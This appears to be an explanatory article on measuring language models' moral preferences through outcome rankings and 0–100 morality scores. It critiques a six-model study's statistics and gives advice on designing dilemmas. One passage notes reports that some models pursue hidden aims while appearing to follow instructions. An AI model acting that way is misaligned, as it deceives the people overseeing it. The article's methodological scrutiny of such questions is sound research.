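# Asking language models to rank outcomes and score their morality from 0 to 100: the method and its pitfalls

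## What rankings and scores can say about a model's values

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. People bring moral questions to these assistants, and researchers have tried to find out which moral priorities the answers follow. One method, which comes from opinion surveys, is to write a dilemma, describe several ways it could end, and ask the model to rank these outcomes from most to least moral. The researcher may also ask the model to score how moral each outcome is from 0 to 100. Often each outcome expresses a value framework, a moral outlook such as utilitarianism (maximise total welfare) or libertarianism (put individual liberty first), so ranking an outcome highly looks like support for its outlook. A 2025 study of six models collected both rankings and scores.

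In social science, elicitation is any set procedure that gets a respondent to express a preference. Eliciting preferences from a model takes little time or money. Interpreting the answers takes more care, because a model can answer the same question in several ways and an answer about morality can have more than one source.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software around the model then samples one token, which means drawing it at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. If a dilemma has outcomes A and B, and the model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3, it will answer A in about seventy of a hundred fresh conversations.

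Temperature (T) is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, A's probability stays at 0.7. At T = 0.5 it becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.60. As T approaches 0, the software picks the more likely token every time. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 24 models, used this deterministic decoding throughout. It makes results easy to reproduce, but an answer with a probability of 0.51 then appears as consistently as one with a probability of 0.99.

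A researcher can recover the 0.7 by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens directly or by drawing many answers and counting. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes both approaches and warns that direct readings shift with the labels and order of the options. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used counting to estimate the "action likelihood", the summed probability of every possible reply that expresses a given action. "A", "I would choose A" and "the former", for example, can all express the same choice. Nobody can list all such replies, and some companies do not disclose token probabilities, so the researchers drew multiple replies at temperature 1, matched each to an action and calculated each action's share. For a true share of 0.7, the standard error is about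 0.14 with ten draws and about 0.05 with a hundred.

Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. When a model reasons first, its answer depends on the sampled reasoning as well as the prompt. Two runs can produce different reasoning and end in different answers, each nearly certain by the time it appears. The token probabilities at the end of a single run therefore understate how much the model's answers vary, and only repeated runs show this variation.

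A model's answer also doesn't always follow from its reasoning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that the sum was correct, began its answer with "No", and then retracted the "No". They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about simple arithmetic. This is a clear example of response-form bias, the part of an answer that comes from the answer format rather than the judgment.

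### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is the answer a model gives when asked directly what it prefers or judges better. A revealed preference is a priority that researchers infer from the model's choices in concrete situations. Mahajan and colleagues collected both for 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. For stated preferences, they asked models to compare two values in the abstract. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 written dilemmas in which an action that serves one value compromises another, and counted which values the models favored. Rankings and morality scores are stated preferences, even when the dilemma is vivid, because the model judges outcomes and does not have to act.

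The term "revealed values" is generous for most of these studies, because the model only picks an option in a story and the pick has no consequences. The distinction between stated and revealed values still matters because of what people usually mean by a value. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, are ordered by importance, and guide action according to their relative importance. By that definition, a verdict on one dilemma is weak evidence of a value. The evidence is stronger if the model shows the same priority in other dilemmas and in choices where nobody has mentioned morality.

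### Whose judgment an answer expresses

Researchers normally take a person's ranking of outcomes to be that person's opinion. This assumption is less safe for a model because of how models are trained. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text by a great many authors. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore treats a pretrained model as a probability distribution over replies from many kinds of speaker, whose beliefs and goals are unlabeled in the training data. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of good conduct.

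When a model ranks an outcome first, the answer may express a steady tendency of the model's own that also shapes what it does elsewhere. It may instead be a prediction of what people would say, or a response that fits the character developers trained the model to present.

The wording of a question can help separate a model's moral judgments from its predictions about people's behaviour. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models stories about a witness to a crime, varying the seriousness of the crime and the closeness of the witness's relationship with the culprit. Each story came with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it. There were 432 prompts per question, each run three times. The average share of answers in favour of reporting was above 0.9 for what is right, around 0.5 for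 what people do, and above 0.9 for what "you" do. In one case, a burglary by the witness's best friend, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting is right but that people do not report.

The models therefore distinguish what is right from what people do. But a model asked what is moral may still be predicting what most people *consider* moral, and the study can't rule this out because no question asked for that prediction. The match between the "right" and "you" answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both answers are a single word with a short justification, and reporting a crime is the expected answer.

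The trained character is harder to separate out, and researchers disagree somewhat about whether anything lies behind it. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, it makes sense to speak of the Assistant's values, and a survey answer is the Assistant's answer. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reaches a similar view from experiments on whether models recognise their own text, concluding that as far as a model has a "self", it is this character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, its values may be a mixture that nobody intended.

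*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants picked up arbitrary quirks from them, such as bringing up crows after an unrelated trigger. This fits the account badly, because it looks more like a learned pattern than the choice of a coherent person. Marks and colleagues themselves leave open whether a model has aims beyond the character's. A ranking can't settle this, since a deep disposition and a well-learned role would both produce it.

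### Order and distance

Suppose one model scores three outcomes 90, 88 and 40, and another scores the same outcomes 90, 50 and 40. The rankings are identical, but the first model puts the middle outcome close to the best and the second puts it close to the worst. A ranking also doesn't show how good or bad a model rates the outcomes overall. A model that scored them 20, 10 and 5 would produce the same ranking while rating all three as bad.

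A ranking is an ordinal measurement, which means it records only the order of the outcomes. Any function that gives larger outputs for larger inputs can be applied to the scores without changing the ranking. For example, one such function changes scores of 90, 88 and 40 to 90, 50 and 40.

Transforming the scores this way can change which outcome has the higher average, even though the order within each dilemma stays the same. For example, suppose the outcome written to express care scores 88 in each of two dilemmas, while the libertarian outcome scores 90 in one and 40 in the other. Care averages 88 and the libertarian outcome averages 65. The same function turns each 88 into 50, so care now averages 50, while the libertarian outcome still averages 65.

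On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, a difference of ten points means the same anywhere on the scale. Only changes of the form ax + b, with a greater than 0, preserve such a scale. For example, halving every score and adding 10 turns 90, 88 and 40 into 55, 54 and 30. The gaps shrink from 2 and 48 to 1 and 24, in the same proportion, and care still leads on average, by 54 to 42.5. Comparisons of averages and of differences require these equal units.

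Asking for a number from 0 to 100 does not make the units equal. A model might make fine distinctions between 80 and 95 and use the rest of the scale coarsely. Jacoby (2011) observes in *Measuring Value Choices* that researchers often treat people's ratings of values as interval data anyway. Anyone who averages morality scores across dilemmas makes the same assumption and should check whether the conclusion depends on it.

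### Why surveys ask people to rank or to rate

Survey researchers have argued for half a century about whether to have people rank values or rate them. The psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose value survey dates from the 1960s, had respondents rank two lists of 18 values each by importance. Supporters of ranking argue that values matter when they compete. Almost everyone will call both honesty and obedience important, and a ranking makes them choose which comes first. Supporters of rating argue that some people hold two values equally dear or don't care about the difference, and that ratings can show this as well as how strongly they hold each value. Jacoby points out that respondents generally answer whatever question they get, so a ranking may create differences that were not there.

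The 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, tested ranking against rating by randomly assigning respondents either to sort 13 qualities of a child by desirability or to rate each on a five-point scale. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the parents in the sample, compares 655 who ranked with 318 who rated. The two groups' average orders were nearly the same, with a Spearman rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones) of 0.966. But the ratings bunched at the top of the scale. Only 3.4% of those who ranked put "acting like a child should" among the three most important qualities, while 24.8% of those who rated called it extremely important.

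The two formats also showed different relationships between values. In the rankings, self-direction (curiosity, good judgment) and conformity (obedience, manners) sat at opposite ends of one dimension. In the ratings, they formed two dimensions with a correlation of 0.678, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The report attributes this to some parents rating everything high. Rankings distort correlations as well, because the ranks add up to a fixed total and one quality can rise only if another falls. Even if respondents ordered five outcomes at random, the ranks of any two would correlate at −0.25. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) also found, using the same survey, that the two formats produced similar average orders but different underlying structures.

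Researchers disagree about whether rankings or ratings are more valid. In the 1980 data, social background explained 44% of the variation between parents on the ranking dimension and 27% on the rating dimension, which favours ranking. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) presented evidence that ratings are more valid. Jacoby compared how people ranked five political values with the ranking implied by their earlier choices among sets of three. The median correlation was 0.70, but it was negative for about 12% of respondents.

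The objection that ranking takes people longer and tires them hardly matters for models, but the argument about ties still applies. Mahajan and colleagues let their models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values, and between 48.2% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral in this way. A forced choice, which allows no tie, abstention or "it depends", would have turned all of these into preferences. The tendency to rate everything high is also a problem with models, since one model may give higher scores overall than another. Schwartz corrects for this in people by adjusting for each respondent's average rating, arguing that only the relative importance of values guides behaviour.

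### Repeatability, stability and validity

Repeatability is how consistently a model gives the same answer to the same prompt. A model that ranks the care outcome first in 19 of 20 runs is highly repeatable on that point. The nearest equivalent for people is to ask them again some weeks later. Schwartz reports correlations between 0.66 and 0.88 for ten values after two weeks in Israel, and between 0.62 and 0.82 after six weeks in Germany. A model starts each new conversation unchanged and with no memory of its earlier answer, so repeated runs measure only the randomness of sampling, which the temperature setting alone can reduce almost to zero. Developers also want consistency, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* describes similar responses to the same prompt as a strong objective of post-training.

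A model's answers are stable if they stay the same when only morally irrelevant features of the question change. For example, a model that ranks the care outcome first should do so whether the prompt lists it first or last. Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the options. Some models' answers changed with the form of the question even in scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian.

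Validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects what the researcher wants to measure. For example, a ranking that puts honesty first is valid evidence that a model prioritizes honesty if the model also acts honestly in concrete cases where honesty has a downside. Repeatability and stability do not guarantee validity, because a model trained to give an approved answer to each moral question would pass both tests however it behaved elsewhere.

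## A complete example: six models, 54 dilemma texts and five outcomes each

O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025), in *The Morality of Probability*, collected both rankings and morality scores from six models to learn what AI systems would prioritize if people let them make decisions. Their design is simple, and they report enough averages for readers to recompute several of their claims.

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, Phi-4 from Microsoft, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. o3-mini and R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Newer models have since superseded all six. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) and currently plans to end outside developers' access to both in January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown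 date for o3-mini. DeepSeek now offers V4.1 Flash. The scores therefore can't be used to judge current models, and the study is useful mainly as an example of the method.

### From 18 dilemmas to 32,400 numbers

O'Doherty's team had a seventh model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 18 dilemmas, three for each of six themes: economics, climate, health, geopolitics, social justice and technology. Each dilemma came in a short version of 15 to 25 words, a medium one of 70 to 90 and a long one of 300 to 340, for a total of 54 texts.

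Every dilemma has five outcomes, one for each of the utilitarian, deontological, virtue, care and libertarian frameworks. The deontological outcome follows universal moral laws of the kind Kant thought reason could establish. The virtue outcome reflects good character and a social duty to live in harmony, and the care outcome reflects empathy and attention to particular relationships. The libertarian outcome protects private property and personal liberty. The researchers write only that "we created" these outcomes, so it is unclear whether Claude drafted them too.

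The paper does not print the dilemmas. In an invented one of the same form, a town's wells are running dry. In the utilitarian outcome, the council sends water wherever it prevents the most suffering. In the deontological outcome, every household receives an equal ration as a right. In the virtue outcome, residents with water to spare share it out of civic duty. In the care outcome, neighbours look after the sick and frail people they know. In the libertarian outcome, the owners of the wells sell water at whatever price buyers accept.

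For each text, the model had to rank the five outcomes from 1 (most moral) to 5 (least moral) and give each a morality score from 0 to 100. One text therefore produced ten numbers, and the 54 texts produced 540. The researchers ran the whole set ten times for each model, which gave 5,400 numbers per model and 32,400 for all six.

The study is smaller than the total suggests. Half of the numbers are scores, and a fifth of those, 3,240, are for libertarian outcomes. They all come from the same 18 dilemmas, each written in three lengths and scored ten times by each of six models. More runs give a better estimate of how a model scores these outcomes, but not of how it would score a libertarian outcome in a nineteenth dilemma.

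The paper also leaves out the exact prompt, the temperature and the order in which the outcomes appeared. The order could matter a good deal. The paper lists the libertarian framework last, and if the prompt always did too, a tendency to rate the last item lower would look exactly like a bias against libertarianism. Presenting the same outcomes in different orders (counterbalancing) would separate the two.

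### Scores by framework and by model

Across all six models, care outcomes averaged 88.59, virtue 87.74, utilitarian 85.53, deontological 81.48 and libertarian 60.95. The averages for each model were as follows.

| Model | Care | Virtue | Utilitarian | Deontological | Libertarian | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (recovered) | 91.6 | 91.6 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 57.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 90.1 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 61.3 | 81.7 |
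| o3-mini | 88.9 | 87.5 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 60.3 | 79.2 |
| Phi-4 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 66.6 | 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.7 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 80.8 | 64.8 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 78.5 | 55.7 | 78.6 |

The published breakdown has no row for GPT-4.1, but its scores can be calculated from the six-model means and the other five models' scores. The mean libertarian score is 60.95, so the six scores total 365.70. The other five models account for 308.61, which leaves 57.09 for GPT-4.1. Repeating the calculation for the other four outcomes gives GPT-4.1 five scores that average 82.6 and span 34.5 points, both of which match the summary for GPT-4.1 elsewhere in the paper.

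The averages for the top four frameworks lie within about 7 points of each other, and the libertarian average is 20.5 points below the lowest of them. A rough calculation shows which of these differences would probably remain with a new set of dilemmas. The published standard deviations are 6.53 for care and 5.44 for virtue. If they describe the spread across the 18 dilemmas, and the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(6.53²/18 + 5.44²/18), or about 2.0 points. Care leads virtue by only 0.85 points, so that difference could easily disappear. For the deontological and libertarian averages, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 4.2 points. The gap between them is nearly five times as large, so it would probably remain.

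All six models gave libertarian outcomes the lowest average score, but they agreed on little else. O'Doherty and colleagues write in their abstract that all models rated care and virtue outcomes most moral, but they acknowledge later in the paper that Phi-4 gave its highest average score to utilitarian outcomes. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini scored deontological outcomes slightly above utilitarian ones, while the other four models did the opposite. Libertarian outcomes also came last in the rankings, but for some models the top-ranked outcome was not the one with the highest average score.

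The researchers describe libertarian outcomes as "consistently penalised" and report a widespread aversion to them. But these outcomes averaged 61, which is above the middle of the scale, and few scores of any kind fell below 50. The published task description doesn't define a score of 50, so it is hard to know whether 61 means mild approval or disapproval. The scores do support the weaker claim that the models judged these libertarian outcomes less moral than the alternatives beside them.

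The gap between the highest and lowest framework average also differed by model: it was 34.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 20.6 for Phi-4. O'Doherty and colleagues call Phi-4 the most consistent model because its averages are close together. This is different from repeatability, on which Phi-4 ranked last.

### Do reasoning models see a smaller gap?

In the text of the paper, the two reasoning models average 91.4 for care outcomes and 66.3 for libertarian outcomes, a gap of 25.1 points. The other four models average 89.2 and 60.4, a gap of 28.8 points. On these figures, the reasoning models score libertarian outcomes slightly less harshly.

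The figures for individual models contradict this. R1 and o3-mini average 87.7 and 88.9 for care, so their joint average is 88.3, not 91.4. Their libertarian scores of 55.7 and 60.3 average 58.0, which makes the gap 30.3 points. The other four models average 88.7 for care and 62.4 for libertarian, a gap of 26.3 points. Unless the researchers used a kind of average they don't describe, the reasoning models have the larger gap.

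The corrected numbers also don't show that reasoning widens the gap between care and libertarian outcomes. GPT-4.1 has the largest gap and Phi-4 the smallest, at 16.9 points, and neither is a reasoning model. One unusual model can change the result when comparing a group of two with a group of four. Without Phi-4, the gap for non-reasoning models rises to 29.4, almost the same as for the reasoning models.

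### How the theme changes the scores

O'Doherty and colleagues report the effect of each theme as a percentage of a framework's own average. Libertarian outcomes, for example, scored 15.03% below their average in economics. This is easy to misread as 15 points, but 15.03% of 60.95 is about 9 points. Converted to points on the 0 to 100 scale, the averages for all six models are:

| Theme | Care | Virtue | Utilitarian | Deontological | Libertarian |
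|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.2 | 87.5 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 51.8 |
| Technology | 90.2 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 56.9 |
| Health | 86.3 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 60.3 |
| Climate | 90.2 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 78.6 | 64.7 |
| Social justice | 90.4 | 89.0 | 87.1 | 85.1 | 66.0 |
| Geopolitics | 86.3 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 75.3 | 66.0 |

Average care and virtue scores hardly change from theme to theme, while libertarian averages vary by 14 points and deontological averages by nearly 10. The deontological average is lowest in geopolitics. Libertarian outcomes come last in every theme, but because of these differences, the gap between fourth and fifth place is 32 points in economics and only 9 in geopolitics.

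All five models with a published breakdown also scored libertarian outcomes lower than usual in economics, between 48 and 54. They differed in technology, where GPT-4o and R1 scored these outcomes more than 10% below their usual level, while the scores from Phi-4 and DeepSeek-V3 barely changed.

O'Doherty and colleagues interpret these differences as moral distinctions, suggesting that the models favour self-determination between states, personal freedom in matters of social justice and property rights in climate policy, but collective solutions in economics. This is possible, but each theme contains only three dilemmas, so only three libertarian outcomes. In the invented example of the dry wells, the libertarian outcome also leaves poor households short of water. If the economic dilemmas had similar consequences and the geopolitical ones did not, a model that scored outcomes only by the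 hardship they caused would produce the same pattern.

The paper's statistical test doesn't show whether the theme changes how libertarian outcomes compare with the rest. The test is an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the variation inside the groups, and it finds a modest effect of theme (p = 0.044). But the researchers first averaged over the five outcomes, so the test can only show whether models give higher scores overall in some themes than in others. To answer the question about libertarian outcomes, they would have had to test framework and theme together.

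The paper also understates the size of the theme effect. Partial eta squared is the variation due to theme divided by that variation plus the unexplained variation. The published values of 65.02 and 489.01 give 0.117, but the paper reports 0.050. Dividing instead by the sum of all sources of variation, with the unexplained part counted twice, gives exactly the published number. The same error nearly halves the reported effect of prompt length, which was the larger of the two effects.

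### From scores to values

O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that current models put collective welfare and relationships above individual autonomy, and that alignment efforts (work to make AI systems follow human values) are already steering AI towards empathy. The scores give some support to the first conclusion, though they cover only 18 dilemmas. They can't support the second, because the study didn't compare any model before and after post-training. A model might have learned to favour care outcomes from its original training text.

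The researchers also tried to identify what drives the scores by training a statistical model for each language model to predict its scores from labels for length, theme and framework. They then applied SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The framework label had the most influence, and the libertarian label lowered predictions the most. These results explain the statistical models, whose only inputs were the labels. They confirm that libertarian outcomes scored low, which the averages already show, but they can't show which features of an outcome's wording led a language model to its score.

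Some of the limitations the researchers list damage their conclusions more than their discussion suggests. They accept that even the long dilemmas simplify real decisions, and they warn against assuming that models would act in the world as they answered in the study. Their original question, what AI would do with the authority to decide, therefore remains largely unanswered. They note that answers vary with temperature and random sampling, so an average doesn't describe every reply, and they recommend repeating the study at other temperatures. They could not tell which features of a longer text changed the scores. Time and money also limited them to six models.

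O'Doherty and colleagues also question whether the models' answers are sincere, because other researchers had found that some models pursue hidden aims while appearing to follow instructions. They therefore call their own results on moral preferences "conditional and provisional".

### American and Chinese models

O'Doherty and colleagues found broadly the same order of frameworks in American and Chinese models, with differences they describe as subtle. They describe the Chinese models as leaning towards communitarian and virtue-centred values and away from rules, and the American models as balancing care with principle. They link the Chinese pattern to Confucian benevolence and socialist collectivism, which they think the models picked up from Chinese-language text and Chinese standards in post-training.

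The averages give this claim little support. Compared with the four American models, the two DeepSeek models scored care 0.2 points higher, utilitarian outcomes 1.5 higher, libertarian outcomes 1.1 lower, virtue 1.2 lower and deontological outcomes 2.7 lower. The virtue result contradicts the claim. Although the deontological result fits it, more than half of that difference comes from GPT-4.1 alone. DeepSeek's two models also differ by 9.1 points on libertarian outcomes. Since both Chinese models come from one company, even a large difference might have reflected DeepSeek's methods rather than anything about China.

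The study's definitions of the frameworks also complicate the Confucian explanation. The researchers drew on Confucian thought to define both virtue and care, and they associate the libertarian framework with the US constitution. High scores for care therefore look Confucian partly because of that definition, and the American models scored care just as high. The researchers warn that Claude may have framed the dilemmas in a Western way, and that they could not control for differences in training data, censorship filters or fine-tuning.

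A better test needs more models and some evidence of what people in each country think. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two established surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. One was a moral questionnaire with 36 statements, and they compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The other had 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, and they compared the models' answers with those of several thousand people. They corrected for respondents who rate everything high and then measured how similar the patterns of answers were.

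All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the moral questionnaire, when the models were assigned no nationality, the developer's country made no detectable difference to this tilt toward American answers. Asking the questions in Chinese or telling a model it was from China reduced the tilt only slightly. The statements about care contributed most to the tilt, and removing them shrank it by about a third. Americans and models rated these statements above every other group of statements, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. Chinese and American models did not differ detectably in their preference for care. The questionnaire defines care as avoiding harm to individuals, which is narrower than O'Doherty's definition, but the result still counts against explaining a Chinese model's high care scores by Chinese culture. Haslett and colleagues speculate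 that English training text and the common practice of training models to be harmless may be responsible.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reached a similar result with a survey of national culture covering topics such as individualism and attitudes to authority. They questioned each model in English and in Chinese, telling it to answer as an American, as a Chinese person, or with no nationality specified. DeepSeek-V3 was closer to the American survey results than to the Chinese ones in all six conditions. Only GPT-4.1, when questioned in Chinese, came close to the Chinese results by their strictest standard. Their evidence is less direct because they asked what "the average person" feels, so the models may have been predicting other people's answers.

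An average over mixed dilemmas may still hide national differences. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with four Western models on how acceptable they rated various behaviours. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter about dilemmas involving institutions (an average rating of 2.36, against 2.84 for the Western models) but more permissive about dilemmas between individuals (2.12 against 1.79). In English, the difference on institutional dilemmas was smaller (2.71 against 2.94). A second study with other scenarios and model versions again found DeepSeek stricter about institutions in Mandarin, but its greater permissiveness about personal dilemmas nearly vanished. The researchers think moderation of particular topics in DeepSeek's Mandarin training is a likelier cause than a general outlook absorbed from Chinese institutions.

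## Writing the dilemmas, the outcomes and the question

O'Doherty and colleagues found that six models gave low scores to 18 libertarian outcomes. Those scores are evidence about libertarianism only to the extent that the outcomes represent it well. A researcher designing such a study must decide who writes the outcomes, how many to show at once, how much detail to give and whose judgment to ask for. Any of these choices can change which framework ranks first.

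### Who writes the outcomes

Researchers can write outcomes themselves, borrow them from published studies or have a model write them. Writing by hand gives the most control, but it is slow, and a writer who dislikes a framework may represent it badly without noticing. Published dilemmas often come with human answers for comparison, though the model being tested may have been trained on both. A model can write thousands of new dilemmas with little effort, but the results then depend partly on how that model represents each framework.

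Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, had GPT-4o write more than 2,500 dilemmas. Each had six possible actions, one for each foundation in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgments to authority, care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They required every action to be as convincing as the others, to make sense on its own and to avoid words that reveal its foundation. GPT-4o then graded the dilemmas on 20 questions, and the team kept 1,079. One author graded a tenth of them by hand and agreed with GPT-4o in over 92% of cases.

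GPT-4o was also one of the nine models tested. If its concept of loyalty is narrow, it may write a poor loyalty option, approve that option when grading and then reject it when answering.

One of their dilemmas shows how this could happen. A manager at a software company discovers a flaw that could expose users' personal data. In the care option, the manager tells all affected users immediately and helps them secure their data. In the loyalty option, the manager first works with the team to deal with the flaw internally. A model that rejects the loyalty option may be responding to the delay in warning users. A loyal manager could also have warned them at once and refused to blame a colleague in public.

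Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that equally compelling options were hard to write. By their count, care appears in 1,068 of the final dilemmas, but loyalty in only 821 and sanctity in only 803. Models seldom chose loyalty or sanctity.

The rule that all options must be equally convincing should also specify who must find them convincing. If GPT-4o found all six options equally convincing, it would have no preference left to measure. Each option should instead convince people who already hold the view behind it. One of the 20 grading questions covers this, but the answers came from GPT-4o, not from people who hold those views.

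### Is it the framework or the outcome?

A score reflects a model's response to everything in the outcome, including who gets hurt, how practical the plan sounds and how sympathetically the writer describes it. These features average out over many dilemmas if they vary at random. But if the libertarian outcomes are consistently harsher than the others, their scores will partly reflect the harshness, and adding more such dilemmas or more runs will make the average scores more precise without removing that bias.

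Writing several versions of each outcome shows how much the score depends on the version. In the invented dilemma of the dry wells, the first version of the libertarian outcome has the owners sell water at whatever price buyers accept. In a second, the owners sell the water and a voluntary fund pays for households that can't afford it. In a third, the council lifts its restrictions so that residents can dig wells and trade water freely. Suppose a model scores these 52, 79 and 70, and scores the care outcome 88. A researcher would report a gap of 36 points between the libertarian and care outcomes with only the first version, but 9 points with only the second. The three libertarian scores average 67 with a standard deviation of 13.7, so the standard error of that average is 13.7/√3, or about 8 points. Different people should write the versions, since one writer may repeat the same slant in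 all three.

Giving the outcomes the same practical result also helps. If every household ends up with enough water in all five outcomes, a lower score for the libertarian one can't be due to a water shortage. This works less well for utilitarianism, which judges an action by its results. If the utilitarian outcome does no more good than the others, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer it.

Blind labelling tests whether readers recognise the intended framework. Human readers get the outcomes in random order, without labels, and assign each to one of the five frameworks. Guessing would give 20% agreement with the intended labels. If readers reach 80%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing, is (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.75. The same readers can rate how harsh and how workable each outcome sounds. A recognisable outcome can still be a caricature, so researchers should also ask committed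 libertarians whether they would defend the libertarian outcome.

Outcomes should also have similar word counts, mention similar numbers of people, and give equal space to benefits and drawbacks. Their tone should match too. "At whatever price buyers accept" and "at a price agreed with each buyer" describe the same sale, but the first sounds more ruthless.

To get evidence that didn't depend on their own outcomes, O'Doherty and colleagues asked each model to write the most moral outcome it could for every dilemma, then score from 0 to 100 how closely that outcome matched each framework. Utilitarianism averaged 77.0, care 72.5, deontology 61.8, virtue 60.5 and libertarianism 39.4. Libertarianism came last again, so poor drafting probably doesn't fully explain its low morality scores. But virtue dropped from second place to fourth, and utilitarianism rose from third to first. These scores measure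 resemblance, not approval, so the 39.4 suggests that the models rarely propose libertarian solutions but doesn't show how they would judge a good one.

### How many outcomes to show at once

Jotautaitė and colleagues presented the options in four ways. A model had to accept or reject a single action, or choose between two, among three or among all six. Covering every combination takes 6 + 15 + 20 + 1 = 42 questions per dilemma, or 45,318 for the whole set. They randomised the order of the options. The results for two of the models were as follows.

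| Foundation | GPT-4o: accepted alone | GPT-4o: chosen from six | Claude-3: accepted alone | Claude-3: chosen from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 91% | 29% | 65% | 26% |
| Sanctity | 83% | 7% | 37% | 7% |
| Liberty | 77% | 18% | 37% | 19% |
| Authority | 76% | 9% | 30% | 10% |
| Fairness | 68% | 33% | 48% | 36% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 4% | 16% | 3% |

GPT-4o accepted far more options than Claude-3 did when each option was presented alone, but the two models gave almost the same answers when they had to choose from six. A researcher who used only single options might conclude that the models had very different values, when they mainly differed in how readily they agreed to a proposal.

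Fairness also moved from fifth place to first for GPT-4o. A consistent respondent could produce this change, although the researchers treat such changes as inconsistency. Suppose a respondent scores the fairness option 95 in six of ten dilemmas and 40 in the other four, and always scores the sanctity option 70. If they accept anything above 50, they will accept sanctity ten times and fairness six times, yet prefer fairness in six of the ten dilemmas. To show inconsistency, a researcher has to compare answers within the same dilemma, for example by finding cases where a model rejects an action when judging it alone but then chooses it over one it had accepted.

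The results for care and fairness are harder to explain this way. When GPT-4o had only those two options, it chose care over fairness by 60% to 40%. With three options, care led fairness in every combination that included both, but by only 1 to 9 points. With six, fairness led by 33% to 29%. Fairness's lead could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points with 1,079 dilemmas, but care's 20-point lead has clearly disappeared.

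One possible cause is vote splitting. If the liberty and sanctity options also protect people from harm, they may draw choices from care but not from fairness. The same could happen in a study with five frameworks, where the care and virtue outcomes may both describe neighbours helping each other, while no other outcome closely resembles the libertarian one. Counting first choices would then understate support for care and virtue.

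The right number of outcomes to show together therefore depends on the claim. Showing one at a time suits a claim about what a model rates as acceptable, while a claim about what it ranks first calls for competing outcomes. When a model scores an outcome beside four alternatives, the score may reflect both acceptability and rank, because a decent outcome can look poor next to better ones. Scoring some outcomes both alone and in the full set would show how large this effect is.

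### How much detail to give

A twenty-word dilemma is easy to control, but the model has to fill in whatever the text omits. Expanding it to 300 words brings it closer to a real decision, but the model can then also react to details that the researcher never thought of as part of the test.

O'Doherty and colleagues found that the shorter versions of their dilemmas received higher scores. In their analysis of variance, length accounts for a sum of squares of 222.49 with 2 degrees of freedom, and the unexplained variation is 489.01 with 90 degrees of freedom. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives 111.2 and 5.43, and the ratio of these, the F statistic, is 20.47. A ratio this large would almost never arise by chance if length made no difference.

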